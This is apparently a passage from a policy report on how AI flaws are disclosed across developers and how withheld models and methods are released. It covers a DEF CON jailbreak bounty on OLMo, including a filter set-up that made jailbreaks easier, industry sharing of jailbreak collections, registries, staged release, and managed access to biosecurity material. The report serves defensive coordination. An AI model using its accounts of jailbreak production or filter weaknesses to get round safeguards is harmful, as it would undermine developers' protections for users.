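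Participants then began mass-producing jailbreaks for $50 each. At the end of the first day, the reviewers stopped paying for single jailbreaks. The change annoyed one security engineer, but he learned to show systematic failures and eventually earned $2,350. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early small payments. They suggest that developers keep paying for single examples but limit the number.

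McGregor and colleagues say the event would have failed without talking to participants in person. A developer that receives reports online can't do this at the same scale, and 28 developers would each have to explain the same things to the same finder. This is a good reason for a shared centre to review each report once for all of them. But 200 reports about one model caused so much work that the centre would need a lot of staff, with knowledge beyond computing. The DEF CON reviewers had to consult legal experts and find out whether a certain chemical formula was dangerous.

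While reading the reports, the reviewers also found a mistake in their own set-up. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo to refuse instead of blocking the answer, which made jailbreaks easier. In a commercial product, one company may supply the model, another may supply the filter, and a third may connect them. A finder who sees only the bad answer cannot tell which company made the mistake, so all three should get the report.

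The trial involved only one developer, so it did not test how competitors would coordinate. It was also a weak test of the appeal. Cattell and colleagues had planned an independent panel, but McGregor and colleagues report that the reviewers came from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes. Volunteers helped participants make their case.

### What the large developers tell each other

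Some large developers have a private arrangement for sharing flaws. On 28 March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, announced that all its member firms had signed an information-sharing agreement. In testimony to a subcommittee, Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, named the six members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* says the agreement covers exploitable flaws, including jailbreaks, as well as threats and worrying new capabilities.

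Members of the Frontier Model Forum have used their agreement to exchange security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. But Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share the reports they receive with competitors. Both may be right, because Longpre and colleagues mainly studied reporting forms and published procedures, which would not reveal a confidential exchange. Outsiders can't check because the full agreement is not public. An online forum comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that they also can't tell whether or how the Forum enforces the agreement, for the same reason.

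An outside researcher cannot rely on the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement to spread her finding. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the sharing as voluntary and between firms. She can report to one member and ask it to tell the others, but she should ask it to confirm which firms it has told, and write to any unconfirmed ones herself.

In the Whisper Leak case, even perfect sharing among the Forum's members would not have reached six of the 11 companies whose services McDonald and Bar Or tested: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Groq, Lambda, Mistral and xAI. Two of these, Mistral and xAI, were among the four that fixed the flaw, so companies outside the Forum can be as willing to act as its members.

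The Forum's founding mandate covered exchange with civil society and government as well as between companies. In an issue brief, Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes developers voluntarily briefing officials about new threats, and asks for clearer legal frameworks and protections for those who share information. As a modest next step, the Forum could publish an address for reporting flaws that affect several members, forward each report, and tell the finder which companies had received it.

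### Where to record an AI flaw

Registries help reach the people a finder cannot notify individually. For ordinary software, a full entry in the CVE catalogue identifies the affected product, the type of weakness and its severity, so a company can quickly check whether it is affected. Cattell and colleagues explain that AI flaws fit this format badly because a hosted model often has no visible version to put in an entry, and there is no agreed list of types of harm. In 2024 they knew of two CVE entries for machine-learning systems, not counting those for the ordinary code around models. One concerned an email filter that revealed enough about its decisions for an outsider to build a copy.

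Several organisations now collect reports of flaws or incidents involving any developer's AI systems. The table uses a comparison by Longpre and colleagues, who examined most of the reporting forms in mid-2025. MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and 0DIN is a bug bounty run by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox.

| System | Accepts anonymous reports | Shares reports with affected parties | Can make reports public | Compulsory fields |
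|---|---|---|---|---:|
| CERT/CC | Yes | Yes | Yes | 13 |
| MITRE ATLAS | No | Yes | No | 15 |
| 0DIN | No | Yes | Yes | 9 |
| AVID | No | No | Yes | 6 |
| AI Incident Database | Yes | No | Yes | 7 |
| FLARE-AI | Yes | Yes | No | 6 |

A system that shares reports is the better choice for a finder who wants somebody to act. Other systems are mainly archives, which can show whether a type of failure keeps recurring but may do nothing to get it fixed.

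AVID's entry *GPT-2 Model Replication* (2023) shows the limits of an archive. AVID published it on 31 March 2023, more than three and a half years after the students released their copy, and it was too late to warn anybody because OpenAI's own weights had been public since 2019. The entry lists OpenAI as the deployer, leaves the developer field empty, and links to the students' post and a news article. It does not record whom the students contacted or whether anyone answered, which a later researcher would need to know to handle the next case.

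### Models that anyone can download

A notice to the developer of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, may reach only a few of the people who run it. The Whisper Leak tests included four versions of Meta's Llama, two run by Groq and two by Lambda, companies that let customers use other developers' models. McDonald and Bar Or thank Meta for its help, but Groq and Lambda each had to protect their own services. DeepSeek's R1 model was exposed at both DeepSeek and Microsoft, and Microsoft's fix did not protect DeepSeek's customers.

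When a flaw is in a model's weights, the developer rarely has a list of everyone it should warn. Tags could help, because a hospital or a small software company could subscribe to the tag for the model it runs, so nobody would have to find it first. But criminals could subscribe just as easily, so a centre would have to check who its subscribers were or send them only what it was ready to make public.

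Notifying people in stages makes sense. The developer and the largest hosting companies can receive the full finding first, since they are few, easy to identify and able to protect many users with a filter. Everyone else would get a public warning soon afterwards, on a fixed date. A longer embargo would not help users nobody can identify, and once the developer releases a corrected version, anyone can compare it with the old one and see what changed.

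Sometimes only the documentation can be fixed. At DEF CON, a policy researcher showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it false, and that its model card could be read as supporting this use. The reviewers changed the card to rule out legal advice. That helps people who read the card before choosing a model, but people who had already downloaded OLMo have no reason to read it again. McGregor and colleagues accept that what to disclose about such a model, and when, is still open.

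### Cost, liability and the danger of a central store

A system that makes reports easier to send also lets bad reports waste more time. If a finder sends a mistaken report to 28 companies and each spends half an hour on it, they lose 14 hours in total. Security researchers warned Longpre and colleagues that near-identical reports, with slightly different prompts, could flood the system, and suggested software that recognises reports with the same meaning. McGregor and colleagues recommend reputation scores, which give priority to people whose earlier reports were sound. Such scores would save reviewers a lot of work, but reports from first-time finders would be reviewed last.

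Small developers would find it hardest to connect their software to a shared system. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that large companies can more easily afford to do so. A small company may prefer an ordinary email, so a centre that wants small companies to take part should keep emailing them.

A finder's liability also grows with the number of companies involved. One developer's safe harbour does not bind the others, so a finder who tests the same attack on 11 services has to check 11 sets of rules. If a model produces sexual images of children, a finder may break the law by keeping them or attaching them to a report, whatever her intentions. FLARE-AI stops such reports at the opening questions and refers the finder to specialist authorities. Child-safety experts suggested that she could also send FLARE-AI a separate report that leaves out the prompts and images.

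A central store of unrepaired flaws would be a target for attackers, who could steal working attacks on many companies at once. FLARE-AI is designed to avoid this by storing nothing by default. But its technical appendix describes tools that let recipients search for reports, update their status and export them in bulk. Those tools would require somebody to store the reports.

Without a central store of reports, nobody can see that three finders have reported the same flaw, or remind a company that has ignored it for a month. A centre could limit the harm from a theft by storing only the names of the affected models, the publication date and which companies have confirmed receipt, while the finder sends the details directly to each company. Someone who stole these records would learn that 11 services shared an unrepaired flaw, but would still have to find the flaw itself.

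## How do research groups coordinate the release of models and methods that others have withheld?

Withholding a model keeps it from the public only until someone else publishes an equivalent. If six groups can build it, any one of them can make it public even if the other five withhold it. Groups coordinate mostly to prevent the one least worried about the risks from deciding for everyone, ideally without giving the most worried group a veto.

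### The unilateralist's curse

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) assume that every group wants what is best for the world and that the groups disagree only about what that is. Some groups overestimate the value of a release and others underestimate it. When any group can act alone, the most optimistic group decides whether the release happens, and that group is also the most likely to have overestimated its value.

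Suppose six groups have each rebuilt a withheld model whose release would do more harm than good, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that all six hold back is 0.9⁶, or about 53%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 47%, even though none of the groups is reckless. With 20 such groups, it would be about 88%.

If N groups each make the mistake with probability p, the chance that somebody publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Bostrom and colleagues derive p by treating each group's estimate as the true value of the action plus a random error. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, each group has a 16% chance of judging the action beneficial, and the chance that somebody acts is about 50% with four groups and 58% with five. If the true value is −3, the chance that any of five groups acts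 is less than 1%. The curse therefore matters most for mildly harmful releases, about which sensible people can disagree, and GPT-2 may well have been one of them.

The number of groups able to publish also matters. Nearly 500 organisations contributed papers to ICML, a large machine-learning conference, in 2020, according to Shevlane. If each had a one in 1,000 chance of releasing a particular model, the chance that at least one would release it would still be 39%. However, most could not have afforded to train the largest models, and cost probably does more than goodwill to prevent others from releasing a withheld model. GPT-3 took at least ten times as much computing to train as its predecessor, GPT-2, and Meta's deliberate copy of GPT-3, OPT-175B, came two years after the original.

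These calculations assume that each group decides independently, but the first release affects the other groups' decisions. Once people can download a comparable model, the remaining groups have less reason to withhold theirs. Grover's developers gave this reason for publishing their largest generator.

### What changes when groups compare notes

If the six groups share their estimates before anyone acts, many of their mistakes cancel out. The table continues the example, in which each group alone has a 10% chance of wrongly favouring release. In the right-hand column, half of the variance in each group's error comes from a mistake that all six share.

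| How the groups decide | Chance of a harmful release if errors are independent | Chance if half the error is shared |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any one group may publish | 47% | 32% |
| At least four of the six must favour release | 0.1% | 4% |
| They average their estimates and publish if the average is positive | 0.1% | 5% |

The right-hand column is more realistic, because AI researchers read the same papers and test their models in similar ways. If they all overlook the same misuse, talking to one another won't reveal it. Consulting someone with different knowledge, such as a fraud expert, would help more.

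Groups can't always consult each other, because they may not know who else has the model, and the facts they would need to discuss may be dangerous to spread. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a group in this position should require a larger expected benefit before it acts. In their simplified mathematical model, the best threshold is 0.54 standard deviations above zero when two groups could act and one standard deviation above zero when four could. Less formally, a group can imagine that all the others have chosen to hold back and ask what they might have noticed.

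In 2019, Hugging Face, AI21 and NVIDIA all held back models or weights, apparently out of courtesy to OpenAI or fear of bad publicity. Their restraint was therefore little evidence that releasing GPT-2 would be harmful, though the Brown students who replicated the model could have taken it as a sign that all three companies thought release was risky. An outside replicator who wants to learn from other groups' restraint has to ask them for their reasons.

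If groups vote on a release, it is hard to decide who should take part. Bostrom and colleagues note that people who think a project is a bad idea tend not to acquire the means to carry it out. A vote among groups that have already trained a copy would leave those people out, along with everyone the release might harm. There is also little reason to count the vote of a group that intends to publish regardless of the outcome.

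Scientists have sometimes managed to pause research collectively. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in California the following February, where they agreed on guidelines. A similar agreement on AI models would need to include students with free cloud computing, whom organizers could easily overlook.

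### When one cautious group blocks a good release

Requiring every group's consent can also block releases that would do more good than harm. If all six groups must agree and each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 47% chance that at least one blocks the release. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where one permanent member can veto a resolution that all the others support.

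A cautious AI group usually can't stop another from publishing, but it could if researchers customarily waited when a colleague had safety concerns. Buck Shlegeris persuaded Connor Leahy that researchers should get used to doing this. If everyone did so with no limit on the wait, the most worried colleague would decide whether work was published. A release notice with a fixed date leaves that decision with the sender. It therefore can't fully solve the unilateralist's curse, since an optimistic sender may hear every objection and publish anyway.

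A more general objection to deferring to the group comes from history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most colleagues with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is not at all clear that their principle would have improved on what people actually did. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a critique of their argument, emphasizes this concession.

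They reply that people may remember mavericks who did damage less well than those who were right, and that scholars in past centuries may have been too deferential, so the curse partly corrected for another bias. This is plausible, and it means the right amount of deference depends on which way a field already leans. Academic AI researchers gain status and jobs by publishing, and their colleagues expect them to share code, so they probably lean towards release. A company with a product to protect leans the other way and can present commercial secrecy as caution. The principle therefore seems a better guide for a doctoral student with a copy of a withheld model than for an employee who knows his company is hiding a danger.

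### Staged release

Staged release requires other groups to hold back and the developer to have something new to withhold. Shevlane considers GPT-2 an unusually good candidate for staged release because other researchers were only just becoming able to generate such coherent text. Most AI research advances in small steps, and it is hard to say which step is too dangerous to publish. An employee of the Partnership on AI raised this problem with him and admitted they had no good answer yet.

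A developer that calls its model dangerously new also seems to be claiming a breakthrough. Many researchers took OpenAI's announcement as an attempt to get credit for work they considered ordinary. Such suspicion undermines coordination, because a group that thinks a safety warning is advertising has little reason to respect it. The developer could reduce the suspicion by letting an outside expert confirm what the model can do.

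Looking only for new abilities can also narrow the range of risks a developer studies. OpenAI concentrated on machine-written text, where GPT-2 was clearly ahead, but language models can also help governments search and classify people's messages. Withholding GPT-2 would have done little to prevent this use, because public models were already about as good at those tasks.

The stages have no standard length. Solaiman writes that substantial research on a system's technical and social effects generally takes several weeks, and sometimes months or years. The parts that a developer publishes early may also reveal more than it intends. The Grover team withheld its largest generator of fake news but published its largest detector, which was an adapted version of the generator. Shevlane raises the possibility that somebody could have recovered the generator from the detector.

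### Matching another group's schedule

A group that wants to match another group's release schedule needs to know that schedule and judge which of its own models corresponds to each stage. In 2019, groups mostly compared parameter counts, which are easy to look up but a poor measure of danger. Grover was better than GPT-2 at writing fake news, so publishing a Grover model the same size as a public GPT-2 model did not necessarily carry the same risk.

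Some large companies also withheld their own models in 2019 and 2020. Shevlane lists a Google chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, a Microsoft language model with 17 billion, and a Facebook poker program that could reportedly have helped people cheat online. Microsoft published another chatbot without a small amount of code needed to produce its replies. Withholding the code did little good, because other programmers wrote replacements and one of the chatbot's creators linked to them from its page.

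Managers who can hold a company's researchers to a schedule can also use that power to suppress criticism. In 2020, Google's internal reviewers asked its researcher Timnit Gebru to hold off publishing a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said the paper did not yet meet its academic standards, but many outsiders suspected that it wanted to suppress the discussion. Gebru left the company over the dispute. When a company says it has withheld work for safety, outsiders need at least a short public explanation to judge whether safety was the reason.

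### Sharing agreements and access on request

Under a model-sharing agreement, a developer gives selected outsiders a withheld model. OpenAI's four GPT-2 partners studied how easily disinformation fools people, how extremists might use the model, what biases it had, and how to detect its text. The licence did not allow them to use the model for other projects or pass it on.

Some of these partners were social scientists. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that AI researchers could help a lot with detection, but they had no idea how somebody might use GPT-2 to topple a government in East Africa. Many AI researchers nevertheless felt that testing the model was their job, and some complained that journalists had tried it before they could. They also argued that a model's abilities become clear only when many people try many different things with it.

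A doctoral student at Berkeley agreed with that argument but noted that once public testing shows that people can misuse a model, it is too late to withhold it. A sharing agreement allows earlier testing, but four groups will miss things that thousands would find. Most researchers would also still have a reason to build their own copy, which is how Grover began.

Giving access to anyone with a good reason removes some of that incentive. Meta did this with OPT-175B, letting researchers download the weights after it approved their applications. But Solaiman warns that restricting downloads is unreliable, because an approved user can share a password or send the weights to a friend. She still thinks the restriction is a useful barrier.

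Each approved user can also release the model on their own. If 500 people receive the weights and each has a one in 200 chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is about 92%. Access on request therefore suits a model that would do moderate harm if it leaked, or one that the developer plans to publish within a few months anyway. For anything more dangerous, it is safer to let researchers use the model on the developer's servers.

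Biologists face the same choice with AI tools that could help someone engineer a pathogen. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter proposes restricting such tools while keeping them open to legitimate users. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, says in its event announcement *AIxBio* that access should depend on how risky the tool is, and that security has to be balanced against fairness. Busy reviewers can easily neglect fairness, because they can approve an applicant from a famous university in minutes, while an equally honest researcher working alone may have nothing they can quickly check.

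### Leaving the material with a third party

Researchers can also give sensitive material to an independent organisation that decides who may see it. A Microsoft-led team did this after studying whether AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins to evade the software that DNA manufacturers use to screen orders. The software initially failed to catch the redesigned versions.

Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes a project that began in late 2023. Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann worked directly with the leaders of two DNA manufacturers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. Few outside researchers could reach a chief executive so easily. Horvitz and Wittmann also asked Microsoft's security staff how to handle a vulnerability that had not been fixed, and borrowed a process from computer emergency response teams.

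As the team grew, its members had to decide whom they could safely tell. They reasoned that anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to be included. This rule is sensible for choosing collaborators, because telling such people adds little risk. It is less helpful for deciding whom to warn, because the people who most need to prepare may be unable to repeat the experiment.

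The partners worked in secret for ten months on ways to test and repair the screening software. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, they delayed publication until the repairs were widely adopted. They also consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts about how much to publish. Some wanted full openness so that other researchers could check and extend the work, and others wanted restraint.

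The Tech (2025) reported that *Science* rejected the team's first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. Horvitz was not surprised, since the team was trying to keep the wrong people from reproducing it. The team then arranged for IBBIS, a biosecurity non-profit in Geneva, to hold the sensitive material, and *Science* published the paper in October 2025.

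To see the withheld material, a researcher tells IBBIS who she is, where she works and what she wants it for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews her request. The data and code are divided into tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. She signs an agreement with confidentiality terms before she receives anything. IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS cannot continue. Microsoft funded an endowment to keep the programme running.

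The arrangement solved a problem for *Science*, because qualified readers could check the work without everyone getting the means to misuse it. The team used it again in July 2026, when *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) directed readers to IBBIS for its supplementary data. This shows that the process can work for more than one paper, but not yet that it works for people outside the original team. IBBIS, the custodian, was also not fully independent of the team, since one of its employees, Tessa Alexanian, helped write both papers. To show that it judges requests fairly, IBBIS could publish how many it receives, how many it refuses and how long each takes.

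Giving withheld material to a custodian does not stop another group from repeating the research and publishing everything, because the confidentiality terms bind only those who sign them. The protein study was also closer to a flaw report than to a release notice, since the software companies could fix their products before publication. There may be no such fix for withheld model weights, and a custodian might have to keep them for years.

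In 2019, the Brown students could have achieved much of what they wanted by placing their copy of GPT-2 in the custody of a university or non-profit. The custodian would have tested it, publicly confirmed that two students had matched most of the original's performance, and let other researchers apply to use it. This would have proved that replication was easy without putting the weights online, but somebody would have had to pay for the reviews, and no custodian was available.

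### Whom would a replicator notify?

In *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools*, Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi describe a biosecurity consortium that expects reports of problems with screening software, maintains a shared definition of dangerous DNA sequences, and coordinates the response to vulnerabilities. Coordination makes sense because a vulnerability in one screening tool often affects others.

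AI researchers have discussed how models should be released, but those who replicate a withheld model have had no agreed place to send a notice. The Partnership on AI ran an initiative called Publication Norms for Responsible AI, and Stanford researchers called for community norms on releasing large models. Solaiman credits both with making room for debate, but wrote in 2023 that the field still had no standards body and no default convener.

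The Partnership on AI cannot impose a policy on its members, but it can influence them. After its 2019 dinner on risky research, one manager at a large laboratory wanted to look into adding a check for malicious uses to the company's review of papers. A similar conversation could persuade companies to name a contact for release notices. The Partnership could also receive the notices, since it knows the large developers and has already advised Salesforce on a release. It would need to monitor an inbox, forward each notice within a day or two, and tell the sender who had received it.

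AI conferences are less well placed to do this. They review papers on scientific merit, and Shevlane explains that authors often put them online during review. In 2020, NeurIPS had authors write statements about their work's broader impact, but these were included in the papers rather than sent privately to developers. Organisers can reject a paper that worries them, but they can't take down the author's code or stop others from using it.

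Journals have more control when authors need them to publish, as the protein study showed. Bostrom and colleagues describe how, after two studies that some people thought could help with biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to look out for papers that were especially easy to misuse and to seek outside advice on them. The agreement was not legally binding. AI conferences could adapt this approach by asking authors, on submission, whether they plan to release something that another developer has withheld and whether they have told that developer. These questions could still affect the release if the authors had not yet put their work online.

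### How much time is left in 2026?

Developers were again withholding powerful systems in 2026. Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI restricted the cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open models trail closed ones by four months.

With a four-month lag, an open model of similar strength would typically appear five months before the end of a nine-month staged release like GPT-2's. Four months is also a short time to repair software. Project Zero's timetable allows 90 days for a repair and 30 days for users to install it. If a restricted model found a vulnerability on its first day and the people responsible followed this timetable, they would need almost the whole four months. A vulnerability found a month later would still be open when the comparable model arrived.

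The estimate is too general to serve as a deadline. An open model may match a closed one on most tasks but still be much worse at breaking into computers, or it may catch up on that skill first. A developer may also have had its model for some time before announcing it, which gives the developer longer to prepare. Defenders would be wise to finish the most urgent repairs well before the fourth month.

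A release notice could be more useful in these circumstances than it would have been in 2019, when OpenAI had found little evidence that anyone was planning to misuse GPT-2. If defenders are using a restricted model to repair software, its developer may know which repairs are unfinished. Another group could give two weeks' warning before publishing a model with similar abilities, so that the defenders could fix the most dangerous vulnerabilities first. The group might not want to reveal its launch date to a competitor, so it would be better to send the notice through a coordinator both sides trust. The coordinator could tell the defenders the date and the relevant abilities without naming the group.
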